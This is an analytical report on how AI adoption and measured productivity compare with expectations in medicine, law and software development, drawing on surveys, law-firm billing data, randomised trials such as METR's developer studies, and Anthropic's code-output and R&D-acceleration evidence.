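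### Which hopes have come true

AI has made medical work more efficient, as clinicians hoped, but on a small scale. AI scribes save regular users perhaps a quarter of an hour a day, and AI nearly halves the reading workload in a breast screening programme. Burnout has eased more than the time savings would suggest, though mostly among clinicians who already wanted a scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* quotes Rebecca Mishuris, a co-author of the five-centre study, as saying that the minutes saved probably can't fully explain the changes in burnout. So far, clinicians have not worked shorter evenings or handled substantially more visits.

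There is good evidence that AI improves diagnosis in mammography, but summarizing research, doctors' most popular use of AI, hasn't been tested in the same way. The JAMA paper on OpenEvidence counted doctors' questions but didn't assess whether the answers were right or changed anyone's care. A third of the questions were about treatment and only 13.9% about diagnosis, whereas most published evaluations of medical AI test diagnosis or exam questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where doctors are least able to spot a mistake. The 76% of doctors who see an advantage for their patients may well be right, but no trial has yet tested whether AI research summaries improve patients' health.

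## Law: enthusiasm, use and results

Surveys since 2023 have put the share of lawyers using AI between 11% and 94%. The American Bar Association reported the lowest figure, for 2023, and LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, reported the highest in *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 British legal professionals. Law has no equivalent of medicine's insurance claims and very little published log data, so a forecaster has to check the surveys mainly against each other, a few trials and law firms' billing records.

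### Reconciling the surveys

The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA), whose members manage technology for law firms, asks about firms rather than individual lawyers. In 2025, 80% of firms were "using or exploring" generative AI, according to Law360 Pulse's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare*. The State Bar of Texas surveyed its own lawyers, and its *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that AI use rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026.

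| Survey | Figure | What it counts | Who answered | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association | 11% in 2023, 30% in 2024 | Use of AI tools, with "AI" left undefined | 512 lawyers in private practice (2024) | Professional association |
| State Bar of Texas | 30% in 2024, 62% in 2026 | Lawyers using AI | Texas lawyers | Professional association |
| 8am | 69% | People using general-purpose generative AI for work | More than 1,300 lawyers and staff, September–October 2025 | Sells software to law firms |
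| ILTA | 80% | Firms "using or exploring" generative AI | Nearly 600 firms, 2025 | Association of legal technology staff |
| Law360 | 70% | Firm lawyers using AI at least weekly | 395 firm lawyers, November 2025–January 2026 | News publisher whose parent company also owns LexisNexis |
| Bloomberg Law | 83% | Lawyers using AI at work | 760 lawyers in firms and companies; published June 2026 | Sells legal research and AI tools |

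Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from their dates. Three found use at 30% or 31% in 2024, while the figures for individuals from late 2025 onwards range from 62% to 83%. Law360 Pulse is the exception, with 54% using generative AI between November 2024 and January 2025.

The bar association's 30% is probably too low for 2024. LawNext reported that 22% of respondents didn't know enough about AI to say whether their firm used it, and another 18% didn't know whether it did. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the unsure lawyers' firms resembled the rest, it would be 50%, which is close to Law360 Pulse's figure.

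8am's *The Legal Industry Report 2025* (Black, 2025) found that 31% of respondents used AI in 2024, which is harder to reconcile with Law360 Pulse's 54%. But 45% of those users, or 14% of all respondents, used it daily, and Law360 Pulse also found 14% using it daily. The surveys therefore differed over occasional users. Law360 Pulse gave respondents a list of 15 purposes, which probably reminded some of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

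By late 2025 even that gap had closed. 8am's headline figure was 69%, but only 19% of its respondents said they never used AI for legal work, so 81% used it at least occasionally. The 69% probably leaves out people who use only AI made for lawyers. 8am's frequency answers add up to 71% using AI at least once a week, almost the same as Law360's 70%. That agreement is reassuring because the samples are so different. Only about half of 8am's respondents were partners, over a third were paralegals or office staff, and 83% worked at firms with five lawyers or fewer, according to LawSites (2026).

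Only 46% of 8am's respondents said their firm had adopted general-purpose AI, and 34% said it had adopted legal-specific tools. ILTA's figure of 80% is higher because its firms are larger and because it includes firms that were "exploring" AI. Most of the firms in ILTA's survey were still testing. Nearly 60% of those using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the most common tool, were in a pilot phase, as were 71% of those using Harvey, an AI product for lawyers. Westlaw's AI research tool had the highest rate of full deployment, at 40% of the firms using it, but only 34% of firms used it, so about 14% of all firms had fully deployed it.

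A survey for the Best Law Firms rankings found that 28% of American firms with at least 20 lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%.

A reasonable estimate is that 60% to 80% of American lawyers were using AI at all in mid-2026. Bloomberg Law's 83% falls to between 70% and 80% if AI users were 1.2 to 2.1 times as likely as non-users to answer the survey, the range that the vaccine surveys suggested. The lower end is based on the uncorrected Texas figure of 62%.

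### What lawyers expected and what they noticed

Bloomberg Law provides the most direct test of lawyers' expectations. In 2024 it asked law-firm lawyers how they thought generative AI would affect workloads and billing in the profession, and in 2025 it asked how AI had affected them.

| Effect of AI | Expected in 2024 | Observed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More automated processes and workflows | 75% | 37% |
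| More use of alternatives to hourly billing | 39% | 9% |

The other categories followed the same pattern, and in each one most lawyers answered "no change" in 2025. Fewer lawyers had also seen decreases than had expected them, so lawyers had overestimated change in both directions.

The 2025 answers record lawyers' perceptions of the profession as a whole, so the table doesn't show that half of the hopes for automation came true, or a quarter of those for billing. The 75% all predicted that lawyers would automate more of their work. If that happened, all of them were right, even if some of their colleagues hadn't noticed. A lawyer whose own firm had automated nothing might answer "no change" while another firm was automating its contract reviews. The drop from 75% to 37% therefore shows that AI's effects were less visible than lawyers had expected, but not how much automation increased.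 Measuring that would take records from the firms.

One year was probably too short to test the predictions about automation. Bloomberg Law's analysts think it may have been too early, and the ILTA figures support them, since most tools were still in pilots in 2025. The published predictions also had no deadline. Repeating the survey question now would be a fairer test, because the share of firms with a full rollout has more than doubled.

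About two years after 39% of lawyers expected a shift away from hourly billing, the best available records show none. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) covers invoices from more than 60,000 law firms, mostly small, that use 8am's billing and payment software. Flat fees made up 16% of invoices in the first half of 2025 and 15% in the first half of 2026. The share of firms billing only by the hour rose from 46.6% to 47.7%. Flat fees are only one alternative to hourly billing, and large firms may be moving towards others, such as capped fees.

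Flat fees fell from 68.4% to 64% of immigration firms' invoices, although any AI-driven shift toward them should have appeared in immigration law first. Lawyers who charge a flat fee keep whatever time AI saves them, so heavy users have a good reason to charge that way. In 8am's survey, about 40% of immigration practitioners used AI every day, compared with 28% of all respondents.

### Forecasts that were too low

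8am's 2025 report, by contrast, underestimated how quickly use would grow. Personal use of generative AI had risen only from 27% to 31%, and use by firms had fallen from 24% to 21%. The report described interest as steady and said that "growth isn't exponential". In the next survey, personal use reached 69%. The report did expect larger increases within a year, but nothing in the data pointed to a jump of this size. Extending the earlier rise in personal use along a logistic curve would have given about 35%, which is 34 points too low.

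The two reports also appear to disagree about 2024. ABA Journal's *Legal Industry Report 2025* (2025), an advertisement by 8am's analyst, gives 27% for 2023 and 31% for 2024. LawSites' account of the 2026 report gives 27% for 2024 and 31% for 2025. The first seems to use the year of the survey and the second the year of publication. Survey dates are the right ones for a trend, which makes the series 27% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 69% in autumn 2025. Mixing the two sets of dates would give 31% for both 2024 and 2025 and wrongly suggest that adoption had stalled.

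Some of the jump could be an artefact of the sample, which shrank from more than 2,800 people to about 1,300 and may have changed in mix. But other series jumped at around the same time. Law360 Pulse's figures for weekly use rose from about 41% to 70% in a year. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), from a seller of software for handling legal evidence, puts use among corporate legal teams at 23% in 2024, 52% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. In Ironclad's *State of AI in Legal* (2026), from a seller of contract software, a series fell from 74% to 69% before jumping to 92%. Both companies benefit from high figures, but they also did in the earlier years, when their figures were lower.

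Lawyers themselves were also too cautious about some tasks. In Law360 Pulse's survey of early 2025, most said they had no plans to use generative AI for contract review (55%), for preparing court filings (60%) or for trial preparation (59%). A year later, Law360 reported "double-digit percentage growth" in all three. If that means at least 10 percentage points, the conversion rate can be estimated in the same way as for doctors:

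| Task | Using AI, early 2025 | Planning to | Minimum conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 21% | 23% | 0.43 |
| Court filings | 19% | 21% | 0.48 |
| Trial preparation | 15% | 26% | 0.38 |

These minimums are near the top of the range for doctors, which ran from about a quarter to a half. The lawyers also gave no start date, so plans carried out more than a year later would not count here. As with the doctors, the surveys didn't follow the same people.

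The bar association's members were more accurate about the profession as a whole. According to LawNext, 13% of them thought in 2024 that AI was already mainstream in legal practice, and another 45% expected it to be within three years. By the start of 2026, before those three years were up, 70% of firm lawyers were using it weekly.

### Why frequent users became more neutral

Lawyers' use of AI rose while their opinion of it became less positive. Among firm lawyers who use AI at least three times a week, positive views fell by 22 points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Nearly all of that shift was to neutral views, which rose from 21% to 44%. Among less frequent users, neutral views rose from 41% to 58%.

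Lawyers moving from occasional to frequent use could explain about 15 points of the 22-point fall. If the existing frequent users had kept their opinions, and the newcomers had been occasional users, 38% of whom were positive in 2025, the positive share among frequent users would have fallen from 73% to about 58%. The other seven points could come from newcomers who had not used AI at all a year earlier, only 11% of whom were positive then, or from lawyers who changed their minds.

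Law360 Pulse's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) suggests that lawyers are developing more realistic expectations. Joe Green, chief innovation officer at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, told Law360 that people who push AI eventually run into limits they expected it to overcome. Both explanations are plausible, but the wording of the question also matters. The question is about AI adoption in the legal industry, and "neutral" means that "both the pros and cons are sizable". A lawyer who depends on AI every day could choose that answer because she worries about malpractice claims or how junior lawyers will learn.

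Lawyers' answers about their own work changed much less. The share of frequent users who said AI had made their work easier fell from 94% in 2025 to 86% in 2026. This question is more useful for forecasting use, since use rose greatly even as lawyers' view of the industry cooled.

### Trials of legal work

Researchers have tested AI on legal tasks in several randomised trials, mostly with law students. The first was *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), in which 59 students did realistic assignments with or without GPT-4. The researchers timed the students and graded their work without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 consistently made the students much faster, but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly.

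A second trial, described in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), used two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview is a general model that reasons step by step before it answers, and Vincent AI is a legal product that bases its answers on sources it looks up. Each of the 127 students did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, arranged at random (Michigan Law, 2025). AI improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments (LawSites, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025).

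Students' productivity rose on five of the six assignments, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent. If quality had stayed the same, those gains would mean 25% to 58% less time per assignment. The work of students using o1-preview contained more made-up facts or cases than the work of students without AI, while the work of those using Vincent contained about as many.

In spring 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota, again including Schwarcz, tested whether using AI reduces students' understanding. According to Law360 Pulse's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, about 100 students first wrote a memo summarising the law from a set of materials, and only some could use AI. All of them then answered questions about the materials and applied the law to a set of facts without AI. The students who had used AI wrote better memos faster and also did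 better in the later stages. Schwarcz thinks AI gave them a firmer grasp of the legal framework.

In the last stage, everyone revised their second memo with AI. The weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse. No group revised without AI, which weakens the evidence that AI harms good writers. Some strong memos score well partly by luck, and their writers would tend to score lower on a second attempt with any tool.

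*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment closer to real legal work. People checked debt-collection cases in which the defendant had never responded and the court could rule without a trial. Those with a purpose-built AI assistant were faster and more accurate. The paper also reviews an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. AI that highlighted the relevant passages of a complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. How a tool presents its help can evidently matter as much as whether lawyers use one.

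These results don't necessarily apply to law firms. Students have no clients, supervising partner or years of experience with a particular kind of contract. The researchers chose self-contained tasks, whereas much legal work depends on facts that colleagues know but haven't written down. Few studies have included practising lawyers, and one, reviewed in the same paper, had only four participants. In a field study of legal-aid staff who had AI tools for a month, 90% reported higher productivity, according to *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), but this was their own impression, not a measurement.

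### How much time lawyers say they save

Lawyers report much smaller time savings across a whole week than the trials measured, which would make sense if they use AI for only part of their work. In Bloomberg Law's *Why AI Return on Investment in Legal Will Lag in 2026* (2025), a third of in-house lawyers who used AI at least a few times a month said it saved them under 30 minutes a day, and 22% said 30 minutes to an hour.

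8am's surveys suggest that time savings have spread more slowly than AI use. 8am (2026) emphasises that only 6% of users reported no benefit, down from 16% or 17% a year earlier. But another 33% reported that AI improved only the quality of their work, so 39% of users in the 2026 report saved no time, compared with about 16% in the 2025 report. People who took up AI later may do work that is less suited to it, or the newer questionnaire may have given people with small savings an answer that fitted them better.

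Estimated from the midpoint of each time bracket, the average time saved across all respondents, including non-users, rose from about 1.2 to about 2.5 hours a week. If lawyers really saved this time on billable work and did not fill it with other work, their recorded hours should have fallen by about 3% over the year.

### Hours, rates and profits

Recorded hours have mostly not fallen. In 8am's billing data, solo lawyers recorded nearly 9% more hours in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Firms with 11 or more employees recorded slightly fewer but billed almost 12% more, because they put 49% of their recorded hours on invoices, up from 44%. Hourly rates stayed the same at three of the four firm sizes, and monthly billings rose 5% to 8%. These are measured figures from a very large number of firms, although 8am's customers may have changed between the two years.

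Larger firms' hours have also grown. Thomson Reuters tracks the finances of large and midsized American firms in a quarterly index. The table shows changes from a year earlier, taken from its *Q3 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025), *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) and *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Demand (hours worked for clients) | Hours per lawyer | Rates | Overhead costs |
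|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +3.9% | +0.4% | +7.4% | +7.5% |
| Q4 2025 | +3.3% | +0.4% | +7.1% | +7.2% |
| Q1 2026 | +2.7% | −0.4% | +7.0% | +8.3% |

In the index, "productivity" means hours per lawyer, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the trials. If AI halved the time for every task and clients sent no extra work, this measure would halve too. The measure's small fall in early 2026 could be a first sign of AI saving time, but it could equally reflect hiring. In the next quarter, hours per lawyer rose at the 200 largest firms and fell at midsized ones, according to Thomson Reuters' *LFFI Q2 2026* (2026).

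Law firms are earning much more. Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to record rate increases, strong demand and higher productivity. Reuters' *U.S. law firm profits leapt in 2025, but 'warning signs' loom* (2026) reports that profits at large and midsized firms were 14.1% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year before. Hours rose by about 3% and rates by about 7%, so higher rates account for roughly two thirds of the growth in fees. AI may have helped firms justify the higher rates or take on more matters, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of a good year for mergers.

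In Law360 Pulse's 2025 survey, 41% of lawyers, and 63% of frequent users, expected firms to pass on savings from AI to clients. Clients can pay less despite higher rates if the hours on a matter fall faster than the rate rises. Data on hours per matter would show whether this is happening, but the published data give only total hours. Profits also don't show what individual lawyers earn. Danish researchers have studied individual pay by linking workers' survey answers to their earnings records.

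### Filling the gap in measured use

Law firms' usage logs already contain much of the missing evidence. Some firms told Bloomberg Law what share of their lawyers use legal AI, and Norton Rose Fulbright reported 80%. But firms choose which questions to answer, and each can define a user as it likes. In August 2026 the training company BARBRI concluded that firms were rolling out AI faster than they could measure changes in lawyers' behaviour (LawFuel, *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes*, 2026). Measuring change is also hard for many corporate legal departments, because they kept no consistent records of how long work took before AI.

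Client bills are also a limited source of evidence on AI use, because four in ten law-firm respondents to Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026) said their firm never disclosed AI use in its bills.

Suppliers of legal AI could publish monthly counts of verified lawyers, as OpenEvidence has done for clinicians. Those counts would still leave out a lot of use, since 63% of the Texas lawyers who use AI use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw's CoCounsel, the most popular legal product. Researchers could also look for traces of AI in court filings, which are dated, mostly public and not tied to any one tool, but filings would not show how lawyers use AI for contracts or advice.

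8am may be in the best position of anyone to measure outcomes. It sells AI features inside the same practice-management software that records its customers' time and invoices, so it could compare the change in hours per matter after a firm switched those features on with the change at similar firms that hadn't. Large firms could run randomised trials. Two thirds of the firms with Copilot give it to lawyers who ask for it, so the keenest lawyers get it first. A firm with more requests than licences could instead draw lots among the people who asked, then compare the hours that those with and without licences spend on similar matters.

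## Software: enthusiasm, use and results

Software developers leave a better record of their work than doctors or lawyers do, because version control systems log the date and author of every change. Researchers have also tested AI on developers in several randomised trials, one of which produced the best-known example of a perception gap.

### Enthusiasm and use at Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's respondents took up AI tools quickly while their opinion of them appeared to fall.

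| Year | Use AI tools | Favourable view of AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% |
| 2026 | Not comparable (reworded question) | 62% |

Much of the fall in 2025, from 72% to about 60%, may come from a change in who was asked. In 2024 about 61,000 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI, but only about 46,000 gave an opinion of it, roughly the number who used it or planned to. In 2025 almost everyone who said whether they used AI also gave an opinion. So the 72% seems to leave out the quarter of respondents who had no plans to use AI. If one in five of them had liked it, the 2024 figure for all respondents would also have been about 60%. The earlier fall, from 77% to 72%, doesn't have this problem.

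Whatever the size of the fall, more developers actively distrusted AI tools than trusted them in 2025, and experienced developers were the most sceptical, CIO Dive reported.

The small recovery in 2026, from 60% to 62% favourable, needn't mean that anyone changed their mind, because daily users are more favourable than other respondents and their share grew. In a short survey early in the year, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 58% used AI daily, up from 47% in 2025. If the same share held in the annual survey, where 71% of daily users and 62% of all respondents were favourable, then about 50% of the others were favourable. At those rates, an 11-point increase in the share of daily users would add a little over two points, enough to account for the whole rise.

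In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents were very favourable to AI and 7% were very unfavourable. They were much less positive about their jobs, with 33% unhappy and 22% happy, so developers can evidently like AI tools and still dislike what is happening to their profession.

More frequent users also tend to trust AI more. Early in 2026, 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users said a lack of trust in the results held them back from learning with AI. Daily users may have learned when to trust the tools, or people who already trusted the tools may have become daily users.

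Developers also seem to have carried out their plans more fully than doctors did. In 2024, 14% of respondents didn't use AI but planned to start soon, and a year later use was up by 17 points, a conversion rate of 1.2. A rate above 1 means that people without plans started as well. But if the new "monthly or infrequently" answer option accounts for as much of the rise as possible, the rate drops to 0.2, so the true rate could be anywhere between the doctors' rate and full conversion.

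With so many developers already using AI, hours of use are becoming more informative than the number of users. According to Stack Overflow, 55% of those who used AI daily in 2026 estimated that they used it for at least two hours a day, including 31% who estimated at least four.

### AI's share of the code

By February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was writing about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, according to METR. That share looks small beside the 58% of Stack Overflow's survey respondents who were using AI every day at about the same time.

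The 4% is a minimum for AI's share of commits because it counts only those that carry one product's name. GitHub also hosts coursework, abandoned hobby projects and routine automatic updates, so professionals' work is only part of the total.

Many more developers use Claude Code than its share of commits suggests. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 66% of AI users worked with coding agents, and 66% of those used Claude Code. That is about 44% of AI users, including occasional users of Claude Code.

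At the other extreme, Anthropic's leaders estimate that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, including scripts and experiments, according to The Decoder. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. One employee had not written any code by hand for about five months.

Both figures can be right, since a company that builds a coding agent will be among the first to rely on it, and its staff can use models before anyone else. Forecasters can use the two figures as lower and upper bounds for AI's share of code in 2026, but the range is too wide to show where an ordinary bank or retailer stands. Employers could narrow it by publishing the share of accepted code that agents wrote, using the same definition each quarter.

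### Experiments before 2025

Early experiments mostly found large gains. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) review several in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In one experiment, by Peng and colleagues, developers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. In another, by Weber and colleagues, people with AI tools met their task's requirements at a 65% higher rate.

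Tasks like these are quick to set and easy to mark, but they make AI look better than it would on most professional work. A model's training data probably includes many basic web servers, and the developers could see the automatic tests that their program had to pass. Most professional work means changing a large program that other people wrote, without such tests.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic trial, in which Google randomly assigned 96 of its engineers to do a complex task with or without three AI features. The team's best estimate is that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Engineers who spent more of their day on code gained more. The team warned that the result, which was for Google's internal tools in summer 2024, might not hold for other tools or later dates.

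Field studies, which follow developers through their normal work, found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, commits or pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they go into the program). Becker and colleagues point out that all three counts can rise without any more useful work being done. AI may write longer code that does the same thing, and a developer may split one change into three pull requests. A 30% rise in pull requests is therefore good evidence that developers' habits changed, but weaker evidence that they became more productive.

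### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, tried to avoid both weaknesses by using real tasks and fixing what counted as a task before deciding who could use AI. The trial ran from February to June 2025:

1. METR recruited 16 experienced developers. On average they had worked for five years on the open-source project they would be changing, and those projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.
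2. Each developer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. The final count was 246 tasks.
3. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
4. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
5. The developers did the work, usually recording their screens, and sent it to a colleague on the project for review. They noted how long they had spent before and after the review.
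6. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their times overall.

METR measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so that −50% would mean half the time. It adjusted for the difficulty of each task, using the forecasts from step 3, because chance alone could have given one group harder tasks.

| Who judged | Change in time with AI |
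|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they took 80 minutes with AI, but they actually took 119. The perception gap was 39 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.5. After months of doing the tasks, their estimate of the time saved had changed by only four points. The outside experts, who had no stake in defending how they worked, were further off than the developers.

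The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but recording that a task took 95 minutes requires only a clock. To estimate the effect of AI at the end, they had to imagine how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Random assignment removes that need, because the tasks done without AI provide the comparison. Survey questions about time saved also require people to imagine the comparison, which is a good reason to distrust the answers, even from honest and careful people.

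Developers in the AI group could choose not to use AI when they expected it not to help, so it could hardly have slowed them down if they had judged this well. Unless something in the study's design caused the slowdown, they must have misjudged both when to use AI and how much it helped.

METR looked at 21 possible explanations for the result. It found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. Several of the five are specific to the study's setting, in which experts worked on huge, mature projects with very high standards. Although 93% of the developers had used a language model before, only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR supplied.

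The 19% slowdown in METR's first trial is out of date, because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. METR said at the time that better models might well reverse the result. In its repeat from August 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the keenest users did not take part. That is close to the saving that developers in the first trial wrongly believed they were making. The first trial's gap between belief and measurement is still relevant to interpreting surveys.

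### What developers reported in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about what they gained from AI. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

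METR asked about value separately because even an accurate report of speed can overstate the gain in value. Suppose a researcher's main work used to fill a 40-hour week. With AI it takes 30 hours, and she spends the other ten building dashboards that would have taken her 80 hours by hand. She now does in a week what would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report a threefold gain in speed. But she never built those dashboards before because they weren't worth 80 hours. If they are worth as much as 20 hours of her main work, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours of main work to 60, a 1.5-fold gain.

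For the value questions, respondents estimated the same quantity in different ways. They estimated how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The first and third answers should match, since a person who would deliver half the value would need about twice as long. They differed noticeably, so some respondents were probably giving only rough answers.

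METR removed ten people whose answers looked unreliable. Only about a third of respondents gave answers with no anomalies, and the most common problem was an impossible division of their working time. The main results barely change with stricter or looser filtering, except the median for speed, which is close to a boundary and could shift.

The sample is a bigger weakness than the wording. METR found people through GitHub, university directories, X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. It paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each. Half the sample used Claude Code regularly, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. If people with gains of at least twofold were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a reported share of one half would correspond to a true share of one third.

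METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the early-2025 trial, and METR weakly favors the view that this made their estimates more accurate. They could also have overcorrected, or AI could speed up their work less. A forecaster shouldn't simply adopt their figures, but the difference shows that people's beliefs about such surveys can change their answers.

METR doubted most of the largest claims. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. It was suspicious of two more and couldn't assess another two. It judged that the remaining person really did have agents doing a great deal of work, though with more effect on quantity than on value.

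Asked the same question about different dates, respondents gave median gains of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. They thought their gain had risen by about half in one year and expected it to rise by a quarter in the next. If AI's effect keeps growing at its recent rate, that forecast is too low, although enthusiasts are usually thought to overestimate.

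An annual survey of developers by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development work, showed the opposite trend. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% of the 2026 respondents noticed much less friction in their work than before AI. Managers reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI's output.

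The gains reported for 2026 differ widely between the Atlassian and METR surveys. Someone who saves ten hours in a 40-hour week does what used to take 50 hours, a gain of 1.25 times. About three quarters of Atlassian's respondents are below that level, while the median in METR's sample is well above it. Most of the difference probably comes from the samples, since METR's includes many researchers and heavy users of agents.

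The fall at Atlassian is harder to interpret. Developers may be judging more realistically, or they may have forgotten how long things took before AI and now compare this year's tools with last year's. Their employers may also have filled the saved hours with more work, so the week feels no shorter. Any of these could explain the fall without AI having become less useful, which is unlikely because the tools have improved. 8am's surveys showed a similar pattern among lawyers.

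### Anthropic's code, staff estimates and measured progress

Anthropic is the one employer for which outsiders can compare code output, staff opinion and results. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged (added to the shared program) eight times as much finished code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own.

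Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, quadrupled their output compared with working without AI. The company suspects the real figure is somewhat lower, citing METR's research.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code still implies a large gain. Kwa assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, in which case standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree.

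A simple version of such a model, for illustration, treats research output as

code^*a* × other work^(1−*a*)

where *a* is the share of the job that consists of coding. If *a* is one third and code rises eightfold, output doubles. If AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be, the true rise in code is fourfold and output grows only 1.6 times. So the argument depends heavily on the assumption about conciseness, which is exactly where Becker and colleagues think counts of code go wrong.

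METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The staff surveys that Anthropic published with its Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 models each had fewer than 20 respondents.

METR then spent 11 weeks, between August and October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it studied computing power, staff numbers, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace.

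| Evidence from Anthropic | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
| Staff's own estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 | Working without AI |
| Kwa's inference from the code figure | More than 2 | Working without coding agents |
| Pace of model improvement, October 2026 | About 2 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The last row is the closest to an outcome measure, but its estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current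 acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence could also support more than one interpretation. Unreleased models matter to the result because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old rate.

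The second and fourth rows of the table measure different things, so the twofold gap between them doesn't show that staff exaggerated their gains. Research needs computing power to run experiments as well as researchers' work. If progress depended equally on both, a fourfold rise in the work alone would double the pace (4^0.5 = 2). The baselines also differ, because staff compared their work with working without AI, while researchers already had some help from AI during METR's baseline period. The evidence is consistent with staff having estimated their gains accurately or having overestimated them.

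After experts expected too much from AI in early 2025, some of the best-informed people expected too little in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Staff who reported large gains in March were at least right that something important was happening.

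### Trials in which everyone keeps AI

Many developers now refuse to work without AI, which makes the design of METR's first trial hard to reuse. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a short research note from November 2026, two METR researchers tried a different design. They randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had the same task, speeding up a script that further trains an AI model, and eight hours of their own active working time.

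Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 45% less human time.

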